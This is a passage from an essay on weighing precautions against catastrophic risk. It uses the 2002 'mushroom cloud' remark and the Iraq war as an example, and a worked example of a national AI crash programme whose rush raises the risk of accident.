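| 1% | A thousandth | 0.001 percentage points | $1 billion | No |
| One in a million | All of it | 0.0001 percentage points | $100 million | No |

The comparison with the bomb is equally apt in all three rows, but the right decision differs from row to row. To tell which row applies, a government needs to know how likely the disaster is and how much the precaution would help, and it cannot learn either from Hiroshima.

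American leaders made a mistake of this kind about real nuclear weapons. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, was asked how close Iraq was to having a bomb. She said there would always be some uncertainty, but that "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud". Nobody doubted that a nuclear explosion would be terrible, but the image gave no evidence of how likely Iraq was to cause one. After the invasion of 2003, inspectors found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The war killed well over 100,000 people and cost the United States more than a trillion dollars, so the government had misjudged *C* as well.

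The formula makes this sort of mistake easy. If *L* is large enough, almost any precaution seems worth its cost, because nobody can prove that it wouldn't lower the probability by one in a billion. The best protection is to ask for evidence about *d*, and to remember that *d* can be negative. Suppose that a government fears a rival's AI and starts a crash programme to build its own first. The programme lowers the chance of a disastrous defeat by 0.1 percentage points, but the rush raises the chance of an equally disastrous accident by 0.2 percentage points. If either disaster would cause a loss of $100 trillion, the programme does $100 billion of harm on average, in addition to the programme's own cost.
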